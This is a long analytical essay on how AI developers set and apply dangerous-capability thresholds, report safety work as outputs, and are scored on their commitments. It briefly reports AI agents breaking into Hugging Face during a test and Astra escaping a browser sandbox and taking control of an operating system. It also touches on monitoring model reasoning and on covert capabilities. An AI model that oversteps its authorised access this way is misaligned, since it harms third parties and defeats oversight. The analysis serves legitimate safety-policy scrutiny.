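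A model's poor result on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers drew out everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

If a model does well on every test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, its developer can build harder tests, ask experts to judge, or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did something close to the third option for sabotage by its own models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not rely solely on its assessments of whether a model had crossed a threshold.

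### How OpenAI came to call Astra "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Although it had not shown that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning in all agentic uses, where it acts by itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

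On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI also worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While attempting the test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported.

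Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it gained full control, starting from an ordinary user account.

Cybersecurity is unusual because testers can confirm a dangerous capability quite directly. They can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works, whereas nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems without human intervention, while the examples it described were led by experts and involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have resolved this doubt cautiously.

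OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after its first warning. The Critical level allows a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it sets no numerical standard for this. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Classifiers and monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced functions. Once Astra had crossed the threshold, the safety of the release depended on how well these safeguards worked, which the capability tests could not show.

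It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited both this incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The incident alone might have led to a pause, although it did not involve Astra.

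OpenAI has no capability level above Critical, so a more capable successor to a Critical model would cross no further threshold. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, and says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. This would give thresholds a numerical value, which most lack. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.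 The measure is also less useful because outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready. In February 2026 it set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", then revised it in April and July. The threshold is now met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it and further acceleration seems likely.

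Doubling the pace of AI progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, since more research does not speed up progress in proportion.

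In July, Anthropic decided that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace but AI tools brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be crossed, because the tools had only offset the shortage and might keep doing only that. This rule makes sense if the concern is runaway acceleration, but it is less reassuring if the concern is that people will no longer understand how their models are built, since a company could hand over much of its research to AI without going any faster.

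Anthropic reported in August that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which reviewed the report with access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures, just below the threshold. With the ninefold baseline above, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 for a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough for such a difference to mean much.

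METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A threshold of this kind is an early warning, so a model can cross it while posing little danger.

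Anthropic changed its position in its IPO filings. It told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it. It based the second statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not believe that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading.

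It makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had recognised a previous acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the redacted details could show rivals how to go faster.

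The consequences of the determination are also vague. The policy then calls for work that Anthropic was largely planning anyway, such as ambitious security research, central records of AI development and better red-teaming. It requires external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic maintains that no current model has crossed it, the company could arguably have met the threshold without triggering the review.

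### What Anthropic's rewrite changed

Anthropic had struggled with fixed thresholds for some time. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and instead required a positive case that a model was still far from each threshold. It also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint" for further testing. It had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not require its ASL-3 protections.

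By February 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to the news summary *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. It also concluded that fixed lists of future safeguards were "overly rigid". Version 3 instead describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. This is more flexible, but the strength of an argument is easier to dispute than whether a company has installed a particular control.

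The rewrite also separated what Anthropic promises to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation. At the threshold for novel weapons, for instance, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers, while it recommends the stronger security for every developer.

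The largest change in Version 3 concerned pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3 dropped this language. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

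A footnote made the old promise weaker than it looked by allowing Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund criticise the company for not correcting that impression.

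Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals can show they have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. It has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure would be greatest.

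Anthropic can still choose to pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company announced a six-week delay in November, postponing the initial training of its next model, and that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic was still willing to slow down after dropping the pledge, but because it was voluntary, outsiders have no assurance that the company will do so again.

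### Whether thresholds reward weak testing

Critics worry that a developer has reasons to find that its models have not crossed the line. The argument has four premises:

1. Crossing a threshold is costly.
2. The developer decides whether a model has crossed it.
3. The evidence is ambiguous enough that weak testing or a generous reading would often go unnoticed.
4. The developer can rewrite the threshold.

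If all four conditions hold, a developer can avoid the burden of safety measures by testing badly or moving the threshold. This creates a temptation to do so, even if no one is dishonest. Staff who have worked on a model for months may sincerely find the reassuring interpretation of a borderline result more convincing.

Decent evidence supports the first premise. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Williams and Freund report that Anthropic conceded its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The second premise is plainly true of both companies, though reviewers such as METR can now dispute a finding in public. The factor of 1.97 supports the third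 premise.

Anthropic's changelog supports the fourth point. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. It revised the automated-research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported in November that the company was considering another policy update, this time to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

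Each change came with a reason worth considering, though the timing looks bad. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. Developers also write thresholds before they know what the next models will be like, so a company that could never correct them would end up guarding against the wrong abilities. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after the July revision.

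The other reply is that developers have made precautionary designations. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that OpenAI's framework guarantees no such practices. That may be true of the text, but OpenAI still delayed parts of Astra's development once it could not rule out the Critical level. A company that always gave in to the temptation to avoid such designations would have waited for proof, or claimed that one browser and one operating system are not "many".

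Anthropic's determination is weaker evidence of restraint, because the rewrite had already made the consequences of such a determination much milder. The company also had other reasons to be open, since it was warning investors about risks nine days before its shares were due to start trading, based on the trading date given in Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. A company can more easily be honest about crossing a threshold when the consequences are mild, but declaring the crossing then does less to improve safety. Outside testers who could announce a crossing themselves would weaken the second premise without making the consequences milder.

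## Why progress is reported as outputs

Years may pass between one crossed capability threshold and the next, so developers need another way to account for their safety work. Several large developers use yearly reports, in which the headline figures are mostly outputs, such as papers, exercises and training sessions.

### What Google and Microsoft count

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) has a page of "responsible AI outcomes to date" that lists more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, $120 million for AI education and training, and 19,000 security professionals who have completed Google's self-assessment of AI risks. But the papers are outputs and the money is an input. The self-assessment figure is a little closer to an outcome, because some of those professionals may have gone on to fix a weakness, but it doesn't show how many did.

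A count of papers also depends on which papers qualify. Google's selection of recent publications "focused on responsible AI" includes studies of misuse and of gaps in safety testing, but also the technical report on Imagen 3, an image generator, and an essay on the use of AI in science. If the 300 papers include many like these last two, the total partly measures research on what AI can do.

The 2025 report also counts over 150 exercises by Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for ways to make the company's products generate harmful content, but it does not state the period. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) puts the same team's total at over 350 exercises "in 2025 alone". The earlier figure reads like a count of everything the team had done so far, so the two should not be compared as yearly totals. If so, the yearly pace more than doubled in 2025, provided Google defined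 an exercise the same way both times. The counts also don't show how long each exercise lasted, which could be an afternoon or a month.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, along with more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", such as systems that affect access to healthcare. Microsoft breaks the sensitive cases down by type and industry, but the number that reviewers changed or stopped would be more useful.

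Under the heading "What we have accomplished at scale", a Microsoft summary page lists training for "nearly 20,000" people, a review of over 100 laws, and consultations with over 250 clinicians about Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. The full report gives the same figures for laws and clinicians but "more than 20,000" for people trained. The two training totals may cover slightly different activities, since the larger one includes "knowledge-sharing programs".

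| Figure | Period | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Google: over 300 papers | All years to February 2025 | Whether anyone used the findings to make a model safer |
| Google: over 150 red-team exercises | Not stated | How long an exercise lasts |
| Google: over 350 red-team exercises | 2025 | How many severe faults the team found, and how many Google fixed |
| Microsoft: training for about 20,000 people | One year | Whether they now work differently |
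| Microsoft: over 100 laws reviewed | One year | Which products became safer as a result |
| Microsoft: over 250 clinicians consulted | Before the release of Copilot Health in May 2026 | How often they found a dangerous answer |

Some of Microsoft's other figures are closer to outcomes because they concern things that went wrong. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28 per cent of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13 per cent, or roughly 80, as "AI-derived harm". The number of cases depends on how many people look for faults and report them, so it could rise while the products were getting safer.

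Both companies also report outcomes for the benefits of AI. Google states that its flood forecasts in Nigeria triggered cash payments that helped more than 3,250 households evacuate and protect their belongings, and that food insecurity fell by 90 per cent. Microsoft's human resources staff handled 20 per cent more cases with its Copilot assistant. These effects are usually easier to measure than the severe harms that safety work is meant to prevent, because they are more common, appear sooner and are easier to trace to their cause.

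### Rare harms and clean tests

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model, and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the "rule of three". If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, n trials would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time.

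Testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

Microsoft reports that people ask over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. If a system answered all of them, even a rate of one dangerous answer in a million would mean more than 50 dangerous answers a day. As an example of a risky question, Microsoft describes a user who asks about calf pain but does not mention a recent long-haul flight. Advice to stretch and rest might be correct for most people but very harmful for someone with a blood clot.

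The 250 clinicians could not have ruled out such a failure rate by hand. At five minutes per answer, checking three million answers would take 250,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for each clinician, and Microsoft would probably have changed the system before they finished. They could still find common faults, which take far fewer trials to detect. A fault that affects one answer in a hundred has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 answers.

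A smaller case shows how little a test with no failures can establish. Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-2, Microsoft had people review more than 2,000 generated images. They found a very small number of ambiguous cases, and Microsoft reports that its safety system blocked all sexualised content involving children. If we treat the images as 2,000 independent trials with no such failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent on the failure rate, or about one in 670. That limit is useful, but a popular image generator can produce millions of images, so even a lower rate could still mean many failures. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and people who want illegal images will write different ones.

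Both companies use automated testing, which makes millions of trials practical, but a person or an automated judge still has to assess the answers. Microsoft reports that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the practice of using one AI model to assess another. If an automated judge misses half of all dangerous answers, three million trials with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below about one in 500,000.

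The trials also have to be independent. A million rewordings of one attack may provide little more evidence than a single trial, because a model that resists the first version will probably resist the rest. For these reasons, the rule of three usually gives the minimum amount of testing needed. A company that has done 350 exercises, or even 350,000 automated tests, often cannot justify an estimate of how frequently its rarest failures occur, but it can always report how many tests it ran.

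### Who deserves credit for a harm that did not happen

Even when a company can see that it stopped an attack, it may struggle to tell which part of its safety work made the difference. Microsoft, like most large developers, protects its models with several layers of safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has three layers, each of which independently stops 90 per cent of the attacks that reach it. Out of 1,000 attacks:

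- the first layer stops 900 and lets 100 through;
- the second stops 90 of those and lets 10 through;
- the third stops 9 of those and lets 1 through.

Removing either the first layer or the third would let 10 attacks through instead of 1. But if the company credits each layer by the number of attacks it stops, the first looks a hundred times as valuable as the third. A manager who used these counts to decide what to cut would probably cut the third layer, which would save some money but make successful attacks ten times as common.

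The best way to measure a safeguard's effect is to compare people who have it with similar people who do not. This is feasible for common harms. Microsoft has advertised a guide to AI for older adults, which covers fraud and scams, and reports that the advertisements appeared more than a billion times. It could have advertised in only half of a set of similar towns and then compared fraud losses between the two halves. No responsible company would run the same experiment with a safeguard against biological weapons, because it would have to remove the safeguard for half of its users.

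Even a genuine outcome can mislead without a comparison. Microsoft reports that the poverty rate in Quincy, Washington, has fallen from 29.4 to 13.1 per cent since the company built a data centre there about 20 years ago. The data centre may well have contributed through jobs and taxes, but the two percentages alone don't show how much of the fall Microsoft caused.

### Late results and confidential details

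Outcomes often arrive too late for a yearly report. Google began applying AI to screening for diabetic eye disease in 2015, and a study in 2016 confirmed that its model was accurate. Trials in India and Thailand, regulatory approval and work with local companies followed. By early 2026 the system had supported nearly a million screenings. That figure is still an output, since the outcome would be the number of people who kept their sight.

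Safety teams usually have much less time. Microsoft launched MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and its successor the following spring. If a team needed a year to learn how often people had misused the first model, it would finish after the second had replaced it. The evidence could still help with later models, but the team would find it awkward to present as this year's progress, whereas it could report a red-team exercise as soon as the exercise ended.

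Companies also report counts to protect confidential information. A company can say that it carried out 350 exercises without helping attackers, but if it disclosed that it had found twelve ways around its safeguards and repaired nine, attackers would know that three remained. Privacy can also limit what companies disclose, because real misuse happens in users' conversations. For example, outsiders could confirm when Anthropic finished its internal report on data retention but could not read it.

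These are good reasons to withhold details, but they don't justify withholding every result. Microsoft's breakdown of its 600 cases shows that a company can group faults by type without explaining how to exploit them. A company could also show its findings to an auditor who reports only the totals, or publish them after fixing the faults. Microsoft did something like the latter with a flaw that let people use Copilot to reach files without leaving a trace in the usual audit logs. After fixing the flaw, it disclosed the problem and reported that a search of over 90 million security records had found no evidence of harm to customers. The finding that nobody seems to have exploited the flaw is far more informative than the number of records searched, which is an output.

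### Something to show for the money

A safety team has to justify its budget to people who may not understand its work. Counts of activities are easy to explain and grow with the budget. If a manager hires twice as many red-teamers, the number of exercises will probably double, while the number of disasters may stay at zero. Outcomes can also be embarrassing to report. Announcing 350 exercises is more comfortable than announcing 350 faults, even though a team that found 350 faults may have done better work.

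The evidence for this last cause is mostly indirect, because budget discussions happen in private. But a simple example with invented numbers shows why the choice of measure would matter to a manager. Suppose a team has 40 person-days for red-teaming and considers two plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 40, lasting one day each | 4, lasting ten days each |
| Method | Repeat known attacks | Search for new attacks |
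| Chance that each exercise finds a new severe fault | 0 | 30 per cent |
| Number to report | 40 | 4 |
| Expected number of new severe faults found | 0 | 1.2 |

Plan A has a count of 40 to Plan B's 4, but Plan B is expected to find 1.2 new faults and Plan A none. Plan B is also riskier, because there is about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴) that all four exercises find nothing. The manager would then have spent 40 person-days and have only "four exercises, no new faults" to report. A cautious manager might prefer Plan A even if nobody had asked for a high count.

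Plan A has some value because a model update can reopen a hole that engineers had closed. If each one-day exercise had a 3 per cent chance of catching an equally severe fault of this kind, the two plans would find the same number on average. But software can repeat known attacks with much less labour. In May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, a tool that turns red-team findings into automated tests. Using it would leave the 40 person-days free for Plan B.

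### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding measurable work can make overall results worse. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but cannot observe the worker's effort on either. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to each measure.

Call the worker's effort on the two tasks t₁ and t₂, and the bonus rates a₁ and a₂. Suppose that an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other, so that the cost to the worker, C, depends only on the total. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, which the full model includes, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

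fixed wage + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If the worker moves an hour from the second task to the first, total effort stays the same and pay changes by a₁ − a₂, the difference between the two tasks' pay rates. Whenever a₁ is larger than a₂, the worker earns most by dropping the second task. To get both tasks done, the employer has to reward them at the same rate. If nobody can measure the second task, a₂ has to be zero, and the worker will put all their effort into the first task if it earns any bonus.

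Holmström and Milgrom also assumed that people will do some work without a bonus, perhaps because they would be bored otherwise. In that case the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even though the first task is easy to measure. A worker on a fixed wage has no financial reason to neglect either task and may be willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Their best-known example is schoolteachers. If a school pays them according to pupils' test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

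In the red-teaming example, the number of exercises is easy to measure and the search for new faults is hard to measure. If the team gets one point per exercise, Plan A earns 40 points and Plan B earns 4. The company could also give points for each new severe fault. Plan B would then earn 4 points plus 1.2 times the value of a fault, so a fault would have to be worth 30 exercises for the plans to tie. A company that values a fault at ten exercises, which might seem generous, would still reward its team more for choosing Plan A.

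The model assumes that the two tasks compete for the same time. If they help each other, a bonus for one can increase the other. A library of old attacks, for example, might give red-teamers ideas for new ones. Many safety researchers also care about whether their work matters, and would search for new faults even if that lowered their count. The model therefore describes a pressure that a company should expect, and isn't evidence that any particular team has given in to it. Google says its content red team does unstructured testing for unexpected risks, which resembles Plan B, and uses automated attacks for broader coverage. If that is accurate, its 350 exercises may have been very valuable, but 350 exercises of the kind in Plan A would have produced the same headline.

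One remedy, which Holmström and Milgrom also analysed, is to give the tasks to different people. A company could set targets for the staff who maintain routine tests, and pay those who look for new faults a fixed salary and judge their work by expert review. It could also stop using the number of exercises as a target and only record it. Pressure to meet targets can distort test scores too.

### The Texas City refinery

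In one well-documented case, managers in the chemical industry relied on the wrong safety measure. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent 11-member panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries.

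Rodriguez (2011) explains in *Impact of BP Baker Report* that the Baker panel looked at process safety, the safety of the chemical operations, rather than personal safety, which concerns how safely individual workers behave. A refinery can do well at one and badly at the other. Personal safety covers accidents such as falls and cuts, which a company can reduce with handrails, gloves and training. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which depend more on the design and maintenance of the plant.

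The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, visited refineries, interviewed staff, ran a survey and studied documents. CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* reports the panel's view that BP had significantly reduced personal injury rates before the explosion. The journalist Izundu quotes the panel's conclusion that BP "mistakenly interpreted" this improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable. A U.S. Department of Energy summary (2007) describes the effect as "a false sense of confidence".

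This could easily happen to competent managers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year and can expect one major explosion every 50 years. New handrails halve the injuries, while maintenance cuts raise the expected rate of explosions to one every 25 years. The managers see injuries fall to 50 a year, and most years still pass without an explosion, so all their figures improve or hold steady even though the risk of an explosion has doubled.

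BP measured an outcome, its injury rate, but mistakenly used the outcomes of one kind of risk as a proxy for another. AI developers could make the same mistake with common and rare harms. A company might reduce the number of insulting or sexual answers its chatbot gives, and publish figures showing the reduction, without making the model any less useful to someone trying to attack a power grid. The common harms are worth reducing for their own sake, but a company needs separate evidence about the severe ones.

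Safety engineers distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator records harm that has already happened, such as the number of injuries last year. A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue pressure valve inspections at a refinery, is meant to change before harm occurs, which gives people time to act. The Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety performance. Leading indicators are especially attractive for rare disasters because lagging indicators stay at zero until a disaster has happened.

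### The case for outputs

Some outputs can be leading indicators too, which is the best argument for reporting them. A red-team exercise, for example, can find faults before anyone misuses the model. Many outputs are also necessary for safety, even if they don't guarantee it. A company with no incident response plan will probably respond slowly when something goes wrong. A very low count can therefore be strong evidence of a problem, even where a high count is only weak evidence of safety.

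Outputs are also easier to audit. Anyone can look for Google's 300 papers, and an auditor could check the records of its 350 exercises in a few days. Estimates of the harm a company has prevented depend on assumptions the company can choose. If regulators or investors relied only on such estimates, a developer might benefit more from hiring someone to produce favorable estimates than from hiring another red-teamer.

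Outputs also seem a fairer basis for judging companies. When disasters are rare, a careless company will usually have the same clean record as a careful one, so judging them by results over a few years mostly rewards luck. A company controls how many exercises it runs and how long they last, so it seems reasonable to hold it responsible for those.

These arguments support publishing some outputs much more than others. The number of exercises would be more informative if the company also gave the person-days spent on them, the number of severe faults found, the share it repaired and the time the repairs took. It would need to keep its definitions the same from year to year. The company could publish most of this without helping attackers, especially if it waited until it had made the repairs.

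A company would also have to show that its output, such as the amount of red-teaming, predicts safety. Comparing products may not show this, because companies tend to test their riskiest products most heavily. The products with the most red-teaming might well have the most problems after release, even if the red-teaming helped a great deal.

An experiment would avoid this. Suppose a company randomly picks ten of 20 similar products for an extra ten-day exercise before release. It repairs whatever the exercises find, then counts the severe faults that outsiders discover over the next six months. If outsiders found 12 in the products without the extra exercise and 5 in those with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction only about 7 per cent of the time, assuming the faults were independent. That would be decent but not conclusive evidence that the exercises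 work, and a second round could strengthen it. The faults would still be only a proxy for harm, though a closer one than the number of exercises. A developer that already runs hundreds of exercises a year could probably run this experiment mainly by reallocating them.

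## Outside scores of whether companies kept their commitments

Companies choose which of their outputs to report, so several outside groups have begun to score companies on the same set of questions. A score may measure whether a company disclosed something, whether it did what it promised, or whether risk fell.

A company that promises to protect its model weights against theft can publish a statement that only a few employees have access to them. The statement may be untrue in practice, because managers may grant exceptions when a project is running late. Even if the company enforces the rule strictly, thieves might get in through a supplier's software. An outside scorer can read the statement but usually can't see the access records, and would hear of a theft only if somebody disclosed it.

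### Sixteen companies and 30 questions

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They scored each company on 30 indicators worth one point each, which required 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

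The average score was 52 per cent (53 per cent in an earlier version of the study). OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed a year after the first group. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

The 17 per cent figure depends on Palantir's score, which the earlier version reports inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, but a table gives it all three points for weight security. If Palantir scored zero, the 16 companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17 per cent. If it earned all three, they earned 11 points, or 23 per cent, and only ten companies scored zero.

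#### From a promise to a yes or a no

The companies promised the White House to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To score this promise, the researchers:

1. turned it into a question, "does the company empower its trust and safety teams?";
2. decided what would count as a yes, namely that the company identifies such a team and that its documents indicate adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both;
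3. searched the company's publications for evidence;
4. gave one point if they found enough evidence and none otherwise.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety staff. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team set up four years earlier, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the company had empowered its trust and safety staff.

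This procedure makes it possible to score a vague promise, but "empowering" is a matter of degree. A team that can delay a launch by a day could earn the same point as one that can cancel it. The documents also don't show whether a team has ever used its authority, and they may describe resources the team never receives. Fortune's sources said this happened with the computing power OpenAI had pledged to its Superalignment team.

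The score for the promise to protect children left out even more. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, because the White House had not specified what would be enough. This treats companies consistently, but a parent could reasonably think that the encryption matters more than the work with those organisations.

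#### How precise the scores are

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about 76 per cent, which is decent for promises this vague. But OpenAI finished only one point ahead of Anthropic, and with 117 initial disagreements, a different pair of scorers might well have reversed the order. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is much harder to attribute to the choice of scorers.

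Companies also received some points without having to act. Anthropic made no models that produce sound or images, so it received all four points for watermarking, which means marking such output so that people can recognise it as AI-generated. Without those four questions, Anthropic's score falls from 80 to 77 per cent. The watermarking average falls further, from 92 per cent across all the companies to 84 per cent among the eight that made such models.

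Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum's members may take their promises more seriously, or may just be large companies that publish a lot. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information. Those two points equal about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

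### Why silence scores zero

A company that keeps a promise without publishing evidence scores zero, the same as one that breaks it. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues still thought it fair to judge them by their disclosures, because the companies had made the commitments publicly and spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also gives each company control over its own score, since it can publish more.

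Secrecy can protect security. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. The researchers accepted that full transparency about weight security could undermine it. But at least one company had earned each point in this area, which suggested to them that the others could disclose more without much danger. Their argument is persuasive for basic facts, since a company can confirm that it has a programme to detect disloyal employees without explaining how the programme works.

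The more often companies fail to disclose what they do, the weaker a score of zero is as evidence that a company has done nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies have a programme against disloyal employees, only a quarter of those mention it in public, and no company falsely claims to have one. A company that mentions no programme then has about a 43 per cent chance of having one, only slightly below the 50 per cent for all companies.

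Bug bounties are different because they only work if outsiders know about them. If half of all companies had a bounty for faults in their AI systems and 95 per cent of those advertised it, a company that didn't advertise one would have only about a 5 per cent chance of having one. The companies averaged 34 per cent on the commitment to reward outside reports, and eight scored zero. Those zeros are probably much better evidence of inaction than the zeros for weight security, even though both lower a company's total by the same amount per question.

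The study therefore measures disclosure well, but its measure of whether companies kept their promises is only as reliable as the companies' own documents. It doesn't measure risk. A company could quickly and substantially raise its score by publishing accurate descriptions of things it had done for years.

### The AI Safety Index

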